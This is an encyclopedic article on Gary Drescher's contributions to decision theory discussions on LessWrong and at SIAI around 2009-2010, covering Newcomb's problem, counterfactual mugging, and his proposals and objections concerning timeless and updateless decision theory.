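# Gary Drescher at the 2010 SIAI decision theory workshop and on LessWrong

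## Drescher, the Singularity Institute and the record of the meetings

Gary Drescher is an artificial intelligence researcher. In his book *Good and Real* (2006), he tries to find room for choice, and ultimately for ethics, in a wholly mechanical universe. In August 2009 he began commenting on LessWrong, a group blog where Eliezer Yudkowsky, Wei Dai, Vladimir Nesov and others were trying to build a new decision theory, a general rule for choosing among actions. Within nine months he had sketched a theory of his own, published an objection to Yudkowsky's, and devised a problem in which an agent loses money by out-reasoning its predictor.

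The blog had grown out of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which Yudkowsky formed in July 2000 to work on the safety of advanced AI. In *AI Risk and Opportunity*, a history he wrote while running the institute, Luke Muehlhauser (2012) traces the interest in decision theory to that work. He says that in 2009 Yudkowsky began blogging about problems he had met in thinking about how to build a "Friendly" AI, and that readers joined in. Muehlhauser compares the result to the Polymath Project, in which the mathematician Tim Gowers invited people to solve problems together online.

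### Choice in a deterministic world

Drescher summarized his views at the 2009 Singularity Summit, SIAI's annual conference, in a talk on what he called choice machines. He asked the audience to imagine a computer program that simulates a small world with agents in it. The program fixes the starting conditions and every later step, so nothing in that world could go otherwise. Yet an agent with fruit on one side and a cliff on the other still does well to work out what would happen if it moved each way, and then move toward the fruit. In Drescher's view, choosing consists of that computation. He argued that denying that a choice takes place because the outcome was fixed all along is like denying that a machine adds up a list of numbers because the total was fixed all along.

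This all depends on counterfactuals, statements about what would be true if something were different. The agent avoids walking off the cliff because it considered what would happen if it did. Drescher mentioned formal accounts of such statements from philosophy and computer science, including those of David Lewis and Judea Pearl, but he doubted that these were necessarily the right ones for making choices.

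Drescher's test case used a property P, which a total state of the universe has if and only if the laws of physics imply that his right hand will be up a billion years later. If he would like the universe of a billion years ago to have had P, he only has to raise his hand. Raising it neither changes the past nor causes anything in it. But in a deterministic universe the position of his hand was fixed too, and Drescher claimed to have exactly as much choice about the ancient fact as about the hand. If he is right, it can make sense to act for the sake of things that the act neither changes nor causes.

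Newcomb's problem has the same structure, but with money at stake. That matters because nobody cares about P, so a reader could accept all this and still suspect a trick of definition.

### Newcomb's problem, opaque and transparent

The philosopher Robert Nozick discussed Newcomb's problem in 1969. You face a small box that holds $1,000 and a large, opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the large box (one-boxing) or both (two-boxing). A reliable predictor has already put the $1,000,000 in the large box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise.

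Rob Bensinger (2021), in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, calls causal decision theory (CDT) the dominant view among working decision theorists. An agent that follows CDT chooses the act with the best causal effects. Nothing it does now can affect the contents of the large box. If it thinks the box is full with probability q, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × q + $1,000, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is.

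Under evidential decision theory (EDT), the traditional rival, the agent chooses the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Suppose the predictor is right with probability p, whichever choice the agent makes. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × p, and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × (1 − p) + $1,000. At p = 0.99, that is $990,000 against $11,000. One-boxing is worth more for any p above 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly better than chance.

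One objection to EDT comes from a case that Brian Skyrms published in 1980, which Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* quotes. In it, a lesion in the artery wall both hardens the arteries and makes people eat more cholesterol, while the cholesterol itself does a little good. Turning down Eggs Benedict would be evidence that your arteries are healthy, but Skyrms thought it would be foolish to turn it down for that reason. Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, the later name of SIAI), disputes that EDT goes wrong in such cases. He maintains in Bensinger's exchange that EDT and CDT give the same answer in the similar case where a lesion causes smoking. Still, anyone who one-boxes needs to explain why it makes sense to choose for the sake of the predictor's past act but not for the sake of the lesion.

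Drescher one-boxed in Newcomb's problem. Two-boxers often complain that the set-up punishes rational people, like an exam that awards marks only for wrong answers. He replied that the exam-taker does not know about the rigging, whereas the player hears of it before choosing and can take it into account.

He then made the large box transparent. The exact rule matters, because it is easy to remember it wrongly. The predictor runs a simulation in which the agent sees $1,000,000 in the large box. It fills the real box if and only if the simulated agent then takes that box alone. So the predictor never asks what the agent would do on seeing an empty box, and an empty box is not a prediction of what the agent will now do. With an accurate simulation, what the agent receives depends on its whole policy, as follows:

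| On seeing $1,000,000, the agent takes | On seeing an empty large box, it takes | The large box is | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large box only | Large box only | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Large box only | Both | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Both | Large box only | Empty | $0 |
| Both | Both | Empty | $1,000 |

Only the first column determines whether the million is there. An agent who finds the box empty can infer that it would have taken both boxes had it found the money, but it learns nothing about its current choice, and it may as well take the $1,000. Demski says people who think in terms of single acts find the transparent version confusing, even ill-defined, because the predictor responds to a policy.

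The hard case is when you can see that the large box is full. CDT and EDT then agree that you should take both boxes, since doing so has better effects and is also better news. Drescher still said to take only the large box. He argued that if you were to take both, the million would not be there, contrary to what you can see. He admitted that he could not hope to make this persuasive in a short talk, and pointed out that people who reject the advice never get to see the million.

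### From boxes to ethics, and the missing theory

Drescher's next example was a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. Both get $99 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $100 and the other gets nothing. Defecting therefore earns each player a dollar more whatever the other does. But if both players are competent, and each knows it, each can infer that the other will reach the same answer about what to do. On that view, each should cooperate. Drescher conceded that real people are rarely so symmetrical. He still thought the argument generalised, because the person you help need not be the person whose help benefits you, and he thought it might offer a way to derive something like the Golden Rule.

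This part of his programme met the most open doubt. In a LessWrong thread about the book, a commenter, apparently Yudkowsky, said he had talked with Drescher at length and thought Drescher was trying to get far too much "ought" out of decision theory, though he still rated *Good and Real* the best reductionist book available. Another commenter, apparently Dai, could not make sense of the counterfactual relation the book relies on. The first commenter replied that Drescher had made partial progress toward a solution but had not offered a well-defined one. Drescher would probably not have disputed this, since he had told his Summit audience that his arguments were intuitive and did not rest on a precise, formal theory.

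LessWrong contributors were developing two candidates for such a theory in the month he arrived. One was Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT). Drescher's *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010) quotes a formulation of it: "You treat your choice as determining the result of the logical computation" that you are running, along with the results of every other instance of that computation and every computation that depends on it. A TDT agent one-boxes because the predictor's simulation is one of those instances.

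Dai set out his theory, which became known as updateless decision theory (UDT), in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The agent picks the output that is best across all the situations it cares about, without first discarding those its evidence rules out. It can still learn from evidence. In one of Dai's examples, an AI predicts the colours of balls drawn from an urn, and the theory reproduces ordinary Bayesian learning. The two theories differ on counterfactual mugging, Nesov's problem about whether to pay after losing a coin toss.

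The dates are close together, and several fall within one week in August 2009. Most come from Rice's timeline, and the rest come from Drescher's activity on LessWrong and from the Summit.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 May 2006 | *Good and Real* appears |
| 19 March 2009 | Nesov posts counterfactual mugging |
| 13 August 2009 | Dai posts what becomes UDT |
| 17 August 2009 | Drescher's first LessWrong comments |
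| 20 August 2009 | Drescher proposes metacircular decision theory (MCDT) in a comment |
| October 2009 | Drescher's Summit talk on choice machines |
| 4 February 2010 | Drescher's only top-level post, on a problem with TDT |
| 18 February 2010 | Dai revises UDT so that the agent chooses among whole policies |
| April 2010 | Drescher proposes the agent-simulates-predictor problem (ASP) |
| 2010 | Yudkowsky's paper on TDT |
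| 19 May 2011 | Vladimir Slepnev publishes ASP on LessWrong |
| 2016 | Drescher's last LessWrong comments |

### What the record shows of the workshop

The main evidence for the meeting itself is Muehlhauser's remark that the discussions of 2009 "led to a decision theory workshop and then a decision theory mailing list". He gave no date, place or names. SIAI was very likely the host, since the remark appears in a history of its work, but he did not say so. No programme, attendance list or minutes appear to be public.

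The name adds to the confusion because the mailing list was also called "decision-theory-workshop". Slepnev (2011), in *Example decision theory problem*, used that name when he told LessWrong readers what the list was working on, and Dai later recalled having posted a proposal to the "decision theory workshop" list in 2011. A mention of the name therefore doesn't prove that a meeting took place. For example, in a LessWrong exchange from around 2010, one commenter credits another with having advanced the state of the art "at decision-theory-workshop". This almost certainly refers to the list, though it sounds like a conference. A later comment in the exchange calls the person Vladimir, which would fit Nesov or Slepnev.

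Even the year of the workshop is inferred. According to Muehlhauser, the workshop took place after the 2009 discussions had begun and before the list existed. Rice writes that Drescher proposed ASP to the list in April 2010. Together, these accounts place the workshop between the middle of 2009 and April 2010. The later limit is uncertain because Rice's source is Slepnev's post, which gives the month but does not say that Drescher first presented the problem on the list. Drescher could have presented it at the workshop.

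The Singularity Institute's *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), a fundraising appeal, lists what the institute had done since the beginning of 2010. The list includes Yudkowsky's TDT paper, the Summits and a "Rationality Minicamp", but no decision theory workshop. The meeting may have been too small to impress donors, or it may have taken place in late 2009, before the period the list covers.

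Muehlhauser, Slepnev and Rice do not name any attendees. The closest thing to testimony that Drescher attended is a remark, apparently by Dai, that he had not been particularly impressed with Drescher until he met him in person. He mentions Drescher's "meta-circular" approach in the same thread, so he was writing after August 2009, but he does not say where or when they met. The workshop and the Summit are both obvious candidates. Drescher was so active in these discussions that it would be surprising if he had missed a workshop that grew out of them, but that is a guess from circumstances, and one could make the same guess about Yudkowsky, Dai and Nesov.

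Drescher, Dai and Slepnev took part in the private decision theory mailing list, which ran on Google Groups. Slepnev described the group as a "small clique" and asked whether its work should move to LessWrong. One person who favoured the move complained that weeks or a month could pass between emails. Muehlhauser wrote that some of the most interesting work in decision theory anywhere was happening on the list. He had first written "most advanced", and a commenter objected that this was in many senses false. The same commenter thought that the LessWrong discussions had done little for TDT and had mainly produced the family of UDT variants.

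A commenter on *Announcing a google group for technical discussion of FAI*, posted after SIAI had become MIRI, recalled that the list had hosted discussions of UDT and called it dormant. The person announcing the new group had never heard of the list. Slepnev had Drescher's permission to publish ASP, but the rest of what Drescher wrote to the list is not public, so his LessWrong comments and his one post are the main evidence of what he argued.

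## Whether to pay after losing the coin toss

One of Drescher's first comments on LessWrong was about *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a problem Nesov had posted five months earlier. In it, Omega, a completely honest being that can predict your decisions, tells you that it tossed a fair coin and you lost. It asks you for $100. If you had won, it would have given you $10,000, but only if you are someone who would pay after losing.

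Before the toss, an agent who would pay after losing expects to gain $4,950 (0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100), while an agent who would refuse expects $0. After a loss, paying costs the agent $100 and brings nothing in return.

Anyone who heard of the game in advance could sign a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if they failed to pay. Nesov ruled this out by having Omega reveal the game only after the toss. In a postscript he ruled out two more reasons to pay. You will never meet Omega again, so you have no reputation to protect. And although every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, the coin is deterministic. It lands the same way in nearly all branches, so hardly any other version of you receives the $10,000.

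### Drescher's earlier version

When Yudkowsky described the problem in July 2009, with stakes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, he credited it to Drescher's *Good and Real*, and he later added a correction. In August he congratulated Dai on a theory that recommends paying, and called the problem "Drescher's(?) Counterfactual Mugging". Dai replied that both the problem and the idea of solving it by not updating were Nesov's. Drescher then explained that section 6.3 of his book has a similar case, the dual-simulation version of Newcomb's problem, in which he argues that the agent should give up the $1,000 even though the large box is empty.

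Yudkowsky's correction gives enough of the rules to show how this works. The large box is transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in it only if it predicts that you would take that box alone both on seeing it full and on seeing it empty, which presumably is why it needs two simulations. It has a 1% error rate. If that means a 1% chance that the box is in the wrong state, the expected payoffs are:

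| On seeing $1,000,000, the agent takes | On seeing an empty large box, it takes | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Large box only | Large box only | $990,000 |
| Large box only | Both | $10,990 |
| Both | Large box only | $10,010 |
| Both | Both | $11,000 |

An agent with the best policy finds the box empty one time in a hundred. It can work out that the predictor has made a mistake, but it has to leave the $1,000 anyway. An agent that would take the $1,000 when the box is empty almost never finds the million. But in the simpler transparent-boxes problem, leaving the $1,000 gains nothing.

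Drescher thought Nesov's version was better. It needs one simulation instead of two, and Omega announces the result of the toss, whereas the agent in the book has to deduce its bad luck. He also found the analysis by Nesov, Yudkowsky and Dai more formal than his own "ad hoc argument". So Drescher seems to have published the basic idea first, and Nesov to have reached it independently and put it more sharply. Someone else may have thought of it in between, since a commenter on Nesov's post cited a 2007 report by the philosopher Kenny Easwaran and said that a person named Korff had also come up with counterfactual mugging.

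### The case for keeping the original odds

In July 2009 Yudkowsky already thought that you should pay, because an agent that expected many such offers and could rewrite itself would turn itself into one that pays. But he admitted that he had no general theory that gives this answer. By the time Omega asks, the agent knows that it has lost and can't win the prize. Yudkowsky wanted to decide as if he did not know this, but he had no formal way to make a choice in one state of knowledge depend on the choice he would make in another.

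Dai supplied one in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, with a program of eight lines. An AI starts with $100. After a loss, the program runs the AI's decision algorithm and subtracts $100 if the output is to pay. After a win, it runs Omega's prediction of what the same algorithm would do after a loss, and adds $10,000 if Omega predicts payment. The AI chooses the output with the best average result. With a perfect predictor, the balances are:

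| Output after a loss | Balance if it loses | Balance if it wins | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The difference is $4,950, the figure Nesov gave. Paying has the higher expected value even if Omega is far from a perfect predictor, as long as paying makes Omega more than one percentage point more likely to predict payment.

An ordinary Bayesian agent would set the probability of a win to zero after learning that it had lost, but Dai's AI does not. It may ignore a possible run of the program only if the AI never receives its present input in that run and the run is logically independent of the AI's output. The winning run meets the first condition because nobody in it tells the AI that it has lost. But Omega's prediction depends on what the AI would do after a loss, so the winning run fails the second condition and stays in the calculation.

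Nesov saw little new in this. He considered it the standard maximization of expected value, applied to a whole strategy instead of a single decision, and he had designed the mugging to show where that works well. Within a week of Dai's post, Yudkowsky wrote in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009) that Nesov and Dai "may have solved" one of the open problems in TDT.

He also saw a serious drawback to not updating. Suppose someone flips a coin. If it lands tails, you wake up in a red room. If it lands heads, someone makes a googolplex of copies of you in green rooms and one copy in a red room. You wake up in a red room. An agent that does not update acts as if the odds were still even, because exactly one copy sees red either way. Yet seeing red seems to be overwhelming evidence for tails, since after heads almost every copy sees green. Yudkowsky called not updating here "a huge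 bullet to bite even by my standards".

Drescher already held a similar view. He said that he and Nesov both favoured using the original probabilities in general, "even in mundane scenarios". When he proposed MCDT a few days later, he stipulated that the agent treat its subjective probabilities as quantum probabilities under many-worlds, with the entire distribution counting as part of the universe. He argued that we effectively do this already whenever we value uncertain outcomes. For example, someone who pays $10 for an even chance of $30 gives weight to both outcomes, although only one will happen.

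This doesn't fully justify paying Omega. The gambler gives weight to both outcomes because they don't yet know which one is real, but the agent in the mugging does know. A better defence, though not one Drescher spelled out in his comments, is that keeping the original odds does no harm in ordinary life. After you lose a normal bet, nothing you do affects what you would have had if you had won. The winning case therefore adds the same amount to the value of every option and leaves their order unchanged. Agents who update and agents who don't will behave alike until something like Omega makes the winnings depend on what you would do after losing. That answers the worry that not updating would lead to silly everyday choices, but it also means that everyday choices provide no evidence for not updating.

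Drescher conceded that the move would eventually need a justification. He and Nesov both thought paying was easier to justify if the toss was a quantum event and many-worlds was true, because the original odds would then describe something physical. But Nesov had ruled out that case in his postscript.

Another possible justification for paying is that, for all you know, you are the simulation inside the predictor, in which case your choice causes the payout. Drescher considered this argument for the transparent boxes in *Good and Real*, but noted that the real agent might assume it is real. Since that assumption is true, it can't lead to a false conclusion about which choice pays more. If so, the case for paying Omega has to work even for an agent who assumes it is real.

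### Why a loser might refuse

An agent that knows it has lost might not care about worlds that did not happen. In a later LessWrong discussion, one commenter described an agent that cares about other versions of itself only if, as far as it now knows, it might be one of them. The commenter saw no inconsistency in this and asked what was wrong with it. A defender of paying conceded that no argument from that agent's values could lead it to care about versions it knows it is not.

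Timing is also a problem for Yudkowsky's argument from self-modification. Before the toss, the best plan is to become someone who pays. After a loss, as several commenters pointed out, the best plan is to keep the $100 and, if the agent expects more offers, to become someone who pays from then on. Nesov's Omega never comes back, so the agent in his problem has no reason to change after losing.

Attempts to make paying more intuitive tend to bring back the considerations that Nesov removed. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined a lottery with two tickets left, one worth $10,000. You are out, so your neighbour Bob spends $100 on a ticket for you, and it loses. Most people would probably pay Bob back. But others in the thread replied that you are friends with Bob and want him to do such favours again. Bob's willingness to hand over a prize also didn't depend on whether you would have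 repaid him.

The defenders' most persuasive reply uses a symmetrical game. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, and afterwards gives you $10,000 if you would have paad had it landed the other way. Agents who take the other outcome into account end up $9,900 ahead however the coin lands, while agents who ignore it keep their $100 and win nothing. The first group is richer in the actual world, so the argument doesn't depend on valuing money in an unreal one. The commenter who proposed the game could not think of a game in which ignoring the other outcome was certain to do better.

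Still, the symmetrical game is different from Nesov's. Critics observed that an EDT agent would also pay in the symmetrical game if it believed that its choices after heads and after tails were closely enough correlated. Such an agent could still refuse to pay in Nesov's game. Defenders answered that the two versions of the agent see different things, so they need not act alike. One defender suggested having Omega ask for $200 after tails and $100 after heads, so that an agent willing to pay after heads would not automatically be willing to pay after tails.

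The commenter who proposed the symmetrical game also made an argument closer to Nesov's set-up. Suppose agents can place an even-money bet on the coin before the toss. An agent that refuses to pay and stakes X dollars on a win ends up with X after a win and −X after a loss. One that pays can stake X − 5,050 instead (a negative stake is a bet on a loss). After a win it has 10,000 + X − 5,050 = X + 4,950. After a loss it has −(X − 5,050) − 100 = −X + 4,950. The agent that pays is $4,950 better off either way. The weakness is that an agent who knew enough to place this bet could also have committed itself to paying, while Nesov's agent knows nothing about the game until it has lost.

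Another objection is that whether an agent who never updates should pay depends on its initial odds. One commenter on Nesov's post invented No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If you meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 × (1 − p) and refusing is worth $10,000 × p, so paying is better only if p is below about 0.33. Some replied that No-mega no longer matters once Omega appears, but an updateless agent can't use Omega's appearance to dismiss No-mega. Others argued that a being who rewards payers is about as likely as one who rewards refusers, so they roughly cancel out. That is plausible, but it assumes particular initial odds, and an agent who started out thinking No-mega likely enough would be right, given those odds, to refuse.

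### A digit of pi instead of a coin

Now suppose Omega uses a distant binary digit of pi instead of a coin, with 0 as a loss and 1 as a win. If you have no idea what the digit is, you give 0 and 1 equal odds, and the expected gain from being a payer is $4,950 as before. But while you can describe a consistent world in which a losing coin landed the other way, a world in which a 0 digit of pi is 1 is mathematically impossible. A defender of paying has to explain both why you should give up real money for the sake of an impossible case and how to reason about what would happen in it.

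Dai and Nesov agreed about the coin, but they apparently disagreed about the digit when they discussed it in 2009. Dai thought an updateless agent should not update on Omega's announcement but could rely on its own calculations. In his view, an agent that will be able to compute the digit later should plan to refuse to pay if it finds a 0. He reasoned that if the digit is 1, Omega's simulation of the agent will also find a 1 and pay, so the agent will get its reward. If the digit is 0, the agent will save $100.

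Nesov replied that Omega wants to know what the agent would do if the digit were 0, even when it is really 1. An agent who plans to refuse on finding a 0 therefore gets nothing when the digit is 1. Nesov concluded that the agent should not update on its own calculations either. His reading fits the original rules better, since Omega's offer depended on what the agent would do after losing. But it requires Omega to simulate an agent that does the arithmetic correctly and gets the wrong answer, and it's unclear what such a simulation would be. With a coin, Omega only has to show the simulated agent a coin that landed the other way.

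Another participant thought the digit was "no more impossible than normal counterfactuals, just more explicitly so". This view has some merit, because in a deterministic universe the starting conditions and the laws of physics rule out the other result of the toss as firmly as arithmetic rules out another digit. Drescher, commenting on TDT and not on the mugging, also doubted that learning a mathematical fact by reasoning differed meaningfully from learning it by observation. If he was right, Dai's distinction between a digit that Omega reports and a digit that the agent computes is hard to defend. The coin is still easier to handle, because we can imagine slightly different starting conditions under the same laws, while nobody has an equally clear way to change one digit of pi and keep the rest of mathematics.

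Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky later developed with Nate Soares, has the same difficulty. An FDT agent asks what would happen if its decision function gave an output that it does not give, which is also a mathematical falsehood. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz complained in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018) that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to compute the probabilities of outcomes on such a supposition, which they acknowledge is the theory's main open question. He asked why the agent should not suppose instead that it is the kind of agent who chooses a given option, since agents of that kind could exist. This might be enough for Nesov's coin, where only the agent's choice raises a mathematical difficulty, but it would not be enough for the digit of pi, which does not depend on what kind of agent you are.

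## Which facts to hold fixed when imagining another choice

On 20 August 2009 Drescher praised Yudkowsky's outline of TDT, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, but asked whether it assumed what it was supposed to prove. A TDT agent in Newcomb's problem treats its choice as setting both its own output and the output of the predictor's simulation. One-boxers and two-boxers disagree about whether to treat the choice this way. A one-boxer thinks that if you took both boxes, the simulated you would have done so too, while a two-boxer thinks the simulation would have stayed as it was, even though it does in fact match your choice.

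Drescher worried that TDT simply built in the one-boxer's answer. He thought the problem would matter more when the two programs were only roughly alike. He had already criticised the philosopher John Leslie for a similar proposal, that you should choose as if you were also choosing for other agents whose causal structure resembles yours.

### Actions worth six and seven

Drescher illustrated the general difficulty with an agent that can take actions A1 to An, worth 1 to n respectively. The agent works out what would follow from each action and picks the best. Suppose it has found that A7 is worth 7 and now considers A6. It reasons that, since it always picks the best action, A6 would have to be worth at least 7 if it picked A6. The inference is valid, but A6 is worth 6. The agent has falsely supposed that it will choose A6 while keeping everything else it knows, including what it knows about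 itself. To avoid the contradiction, it has to leave out some of that knowledge.

Yudkowsky gave a more familiar example in the discussion that followed. If someone you trust tells you that Lee Harvey Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, you conclude that somebody else did. But if you ask what would have happened had Oswald not fired, you usually answer that nobody would have shot Kennedy. You hold fixed the fact that Kennedy was shot in the first case but not in the second. An agent weighing its options needs the second kind of reasoning and has to know which facts to let vary.

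In MCDT, the theory Drescher proposed in the same comment, the agent chooses those facts too. It picks a set of facts to leave out, evaluates each act using the rest, and notes which act it would take and how well it would do. It compares different sets in this way and keeps the one that leads to the best outcome. Since this comparison is also a choice, the agent repeats it using the set it has just picked, and stops when doing so no longer changes what it does. Drescher didn't mind if the full procedure was uncomputable, because an agent could make do with an approximation. (The "FDT" in his comment means Fatalist Decision Theory and has nothing to do with functional decision theory, which came years later.)

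Newcomb's problem shows both the appeal of this and the trouble with it. An agent that holds fixed the fact that the simulation matches its choice, but doesn't hold fixed the contents of the large box, will one-box and probably get $1,000,000. If asked, it will choose to keep reasoning that way. But an agent that starts by holding the contents fixed will also choose to keep its way of reasoning, because it calculates that no longer holding them fixed would lead it to one-box and lose $1,000.

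In *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), Yudkowsky made this objection with a different example. An agent that starts with CDT at 7 a.m. and applies MCDT would adopt TDT for predictors who examine its code after 7, since its new code can affect them, but keep CDT for predictors who examined it earlier. He concluded that MCDT needed a base theory and looked more like a test of whether a theory endorses itself than a complete theory.

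### Yudkowsky's answer to the first objection

TDT avoids the mistake about A6 by borrowing Judea Pearl's method of causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. To see what would happen if a variable had a different value, you cut the arrows leading into it, set the value, and recompute only what lies downstream. A CDT agent does this to its physical act, while a TDT agent does it to the output of its decision computation. The reasons for the output lie upstream, so the agent can't infer anything about whether A6 is better than A7 by supposing that the output is A6. The predictor's simulation lies downstream, so it changes with the output.

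To explain why the simulation belongs downstream, Yudkowsky asked his readers to imagine two calculators, built in the same factory and set to multiply 123 by 456. One goes to Mars and the other to Venus. You have inspected both machines completely but have not done the multiplication, so you don't know what they will display, but you expect them to display the same number. In a causal graph, if neither of two events influences the other, your uncertainty about them should be independent once you know all their common causes. Nothing about the factory remains unknown, so the graph needs another common cause, the unknown answer to the multiplication. An agent that knows its own code and the predictor's, but not yet its decision, is in the same position.

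This is a good argument for putting the unknown answer in the graph, but it doesn't show that choosing amounts to setting that answer. A CDT agent could accept the whole graph and still cut the arrows leading into its physical act, which leaves the prediction unchanged. Yudkowsky complained that such an agent miscalculates, because it considers taking both boxes without expecting the large one to be empty. A two-boxer can reply that every counterfactual supposes something false. Yudkowsky also admitted that writing an algorithm to find the right graph would be difficult, and invited readers to suggest another graph that fitted the same facts.

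Dai doubted that the graphs were necessary. To evaluate A6, his UDT program replaces the agent's code with an instruction to return A6 and computes the result, which is 6. He even wanted the agent to assume, while making predictions, that A6 was its best option, since a similar agent elsewhere would then choose A6 too. The agent would discard the assumption before calculating how good the outcome was. Yudkowsky replied that an agent can't simulate the whole universe exactly from inside it, because the transistors whose states it has not yet computed exert gravity on everything else.

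Drescher replied on 26 August that TDT was more promising than any other decision theory he knew of, "including my own efforts, past and pending", and that MCDT was "hastily specified and too simpleminded to be correct". He agreed that TDT did not make the mistake about A6. He had meant the example to show that there are different kinds of "if", depending on what one holds fixed, and he suggested describing TDT as one of them. A TDT agent would ask what would be true "if-timelessly" it did something, just as a CDT agent asks what would be true "if-causally" it did.

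Drescher preferred this description for a practical reason. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma between him and Yudkowsky, both run roughly the same decision computation, but Drescher wants points for Gary and Yudkowsky wants points for Eliezer. The shared computation doesn't favor either player, so Drescher was reluctant to identify himself with it. He would rather reason as a particular person whose cooperation implies Yudkowsky's.

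He also found a gap in Yudkowsky's treatment of a gene that causes both smoking and cancer. Yudkowsky had argued that an agent who notices its desire to smoke already knows that it has the gene, so smoking gives it no further evidence of the gene. Drescher pointed out that the gene might only strengthen a desire that everyone has. You could then know exactly how much you want to smoke and still not know whether the gene is responsible.

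### A choice about a digit of pi

The next objection was more serious because it gave a case where a TDT agent picks the wrong act. Drescher had asked Yudkowsky what it means for one computation to depend on another. Yudkowsky answered that a computation D depends on a computation C if, given our present mathematical knowledge, supposing various outputs of C lets us infer something new about D's output. In the neatest case, we can infer D's exact output from any possible output of C. A TDT agent treats its choice as setting the output of every computation that depends on its decision computation in this sense.

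*A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* applies this definition to a variant of the transparent-boxes problem. An infallible simulator, D, determines whether the agent would one-box on seeing $1,000,000. A second module, E, determines whether a very distant digit of pi is zero. The agent knows the digit's position but can't compute its value, so it assigns a probability of 0.1 to the digit being zero. The predictor fills the large box if and only if exactly one of D and E outputs yes.

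Suppose the agent sees the $1,000,000. If it one-boxes, D's answer was yes, so E's must have been no. If it takes both boxes, D's answer was no, so E's must have been yes. Either choice settles the digit, so E depends on the choice by Yudkowsky's definition. If the agent cares enough about E's answer being yes, under TDT it takes both boxes to bring this about, even though it has no choice about a digit of pi.

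The payoffs below are for an agent that takes both boxes whenever the large one is empty:

| On seeing $1,000,000, the agent takes | Digit is zero (10%) | Digit is not zero (90%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large box only | Empty, $1,000 | Full, $1,000,000 | $900,100 |
| Both | Full, $1,001,000 | Empty, $1,000 | $101,000 |

Two-boxing costs $799,100 on average, and the digit is zero one time in ten either way.

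One commenter thought the dispute was only about the word "depends", since by Yudkowsky's definition the pH of water depends on a litmus test. Drescher replied that "depends" is a technical term in TDT, with consequences. The agent treats anything that meets the definition as something its choice can change.

Another commenter made a better case for taking both boxes. In the original problem no two-boxer sees the million, but here some do, and all of them also get the digit they wanted. Since they win more than anyone else, the commenter's argument goes, why not choose to be one of them? In 1,000 trials with each kind of agent, two-boxers see the million in about 100, and the digit is zero in all of those. One-boxers see it in about 900, where the digit is never zero, and find the box empty in the other 100, where it is zero. The two-boxers who saw the million would have had their zero anyway.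 Their policy only changed which trials contained the million, and most of the time it lost them the money.

This argument is persuasive about which policy to have, but an agent already looking at the million could still say that it only cares about trials like its own. Drescher gave the same answer he had given for the original transparent boxes, and acknowledged that this was the old dispute again. But his objection to TDT doesn't require winning that dispute, because almost nobody on either side thinks you can choose a digit of pi.

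Yudkowsky offered a related puzzle that he thought should stay unsolvable. You have to pick red or green, and you learn that a simulation of you, given the same information, picked the wrong colour and got shot. Whichever colour you pick, you can infer that the other was right, so the right colour seems to depend on your choice, as the digit did. Drescher was less troubled by this puzzle. He would toss a coin, because both colours are equally bad on the available information.

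### Two ways to repair TDT

Yudkowsky agreed that this part of his theory was unfinished and suggested two repairs. The first was to work out which mathematical facts make other mathematical facts true, and draw them as a graph with arrows and no loops. An arrow would run from the choice to the state of the box, but none would run from the choice to the digit.

Drescher asked what "makes true" could mean here. If it means "logically implies", the arrows will often run both ways. He accepted counterfactuals about events in universes with the right kind of physical laws, but wasn't sure that counterfactuals about mathematics were coherent. One commenter observed that in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so changing one mathematical fact would make every statement true.

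Mathematicians seem to do something like this. They believed that the Taniyama conjecture implied Fermat's Last Theorem before they knew whether the conjecture was true, and they treated that implication very differently from "2 = 1 implies Fermat's Last Theorem", although both are valid. This gives reason to hope for a theory, but it doesn't provide one.

Drescher also thought the first repair would make the rest of TDT redundant. If you had a module that could evaluate mathematical counterfactuals, you could use it to check directly whether one-boxing leads to $1,000,000. Dai said his first version of UDT basically worked this way. He later noted that Yudkowsky had not answered Drescher's question, and said he still didn't understand why TDT needed the extra machinery.

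Yudkowsky preferred the second repair, which treats mathematical facts learned by observation differently from those learned by reasoning. The agent knows only from looking in a box that exactly one of D and E is true. It can therefore model the box's contents as an effect of both D and E. If it then imagines that D were different, the box's contents change but E stays the same.

Drescher doubted this distinction because it is hard to draw in some cases. If a computer proves a theorem and you read the result off the screen, it is unclear whether you learned it by reasoning or by observation. He thought it had to count as reasoning, or TDT would make even worse mistakes. But suppose the predictor has simulated the universe and proved that its laws and starting conditions lead to $1,000,000 in the box. It could tell you this while your eyes are shut, and you would have learned the same troublesome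 fact through a proof.

Yudkowsky tried to make the rule more precise by proposing that once a physical process has finished computing your decision, anything you learn from its results belongs in the causal part of the graph, where influence runs only one way. He illustrated this with a prisoner's dilemma in which Omega tells you that you and Agent X make the same decision. Agent X may be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. If Omega found the match by running both of you, you have no control over X and should defect. But if you can compare your program with X's before either has been run and see that they must agree, you do control X.

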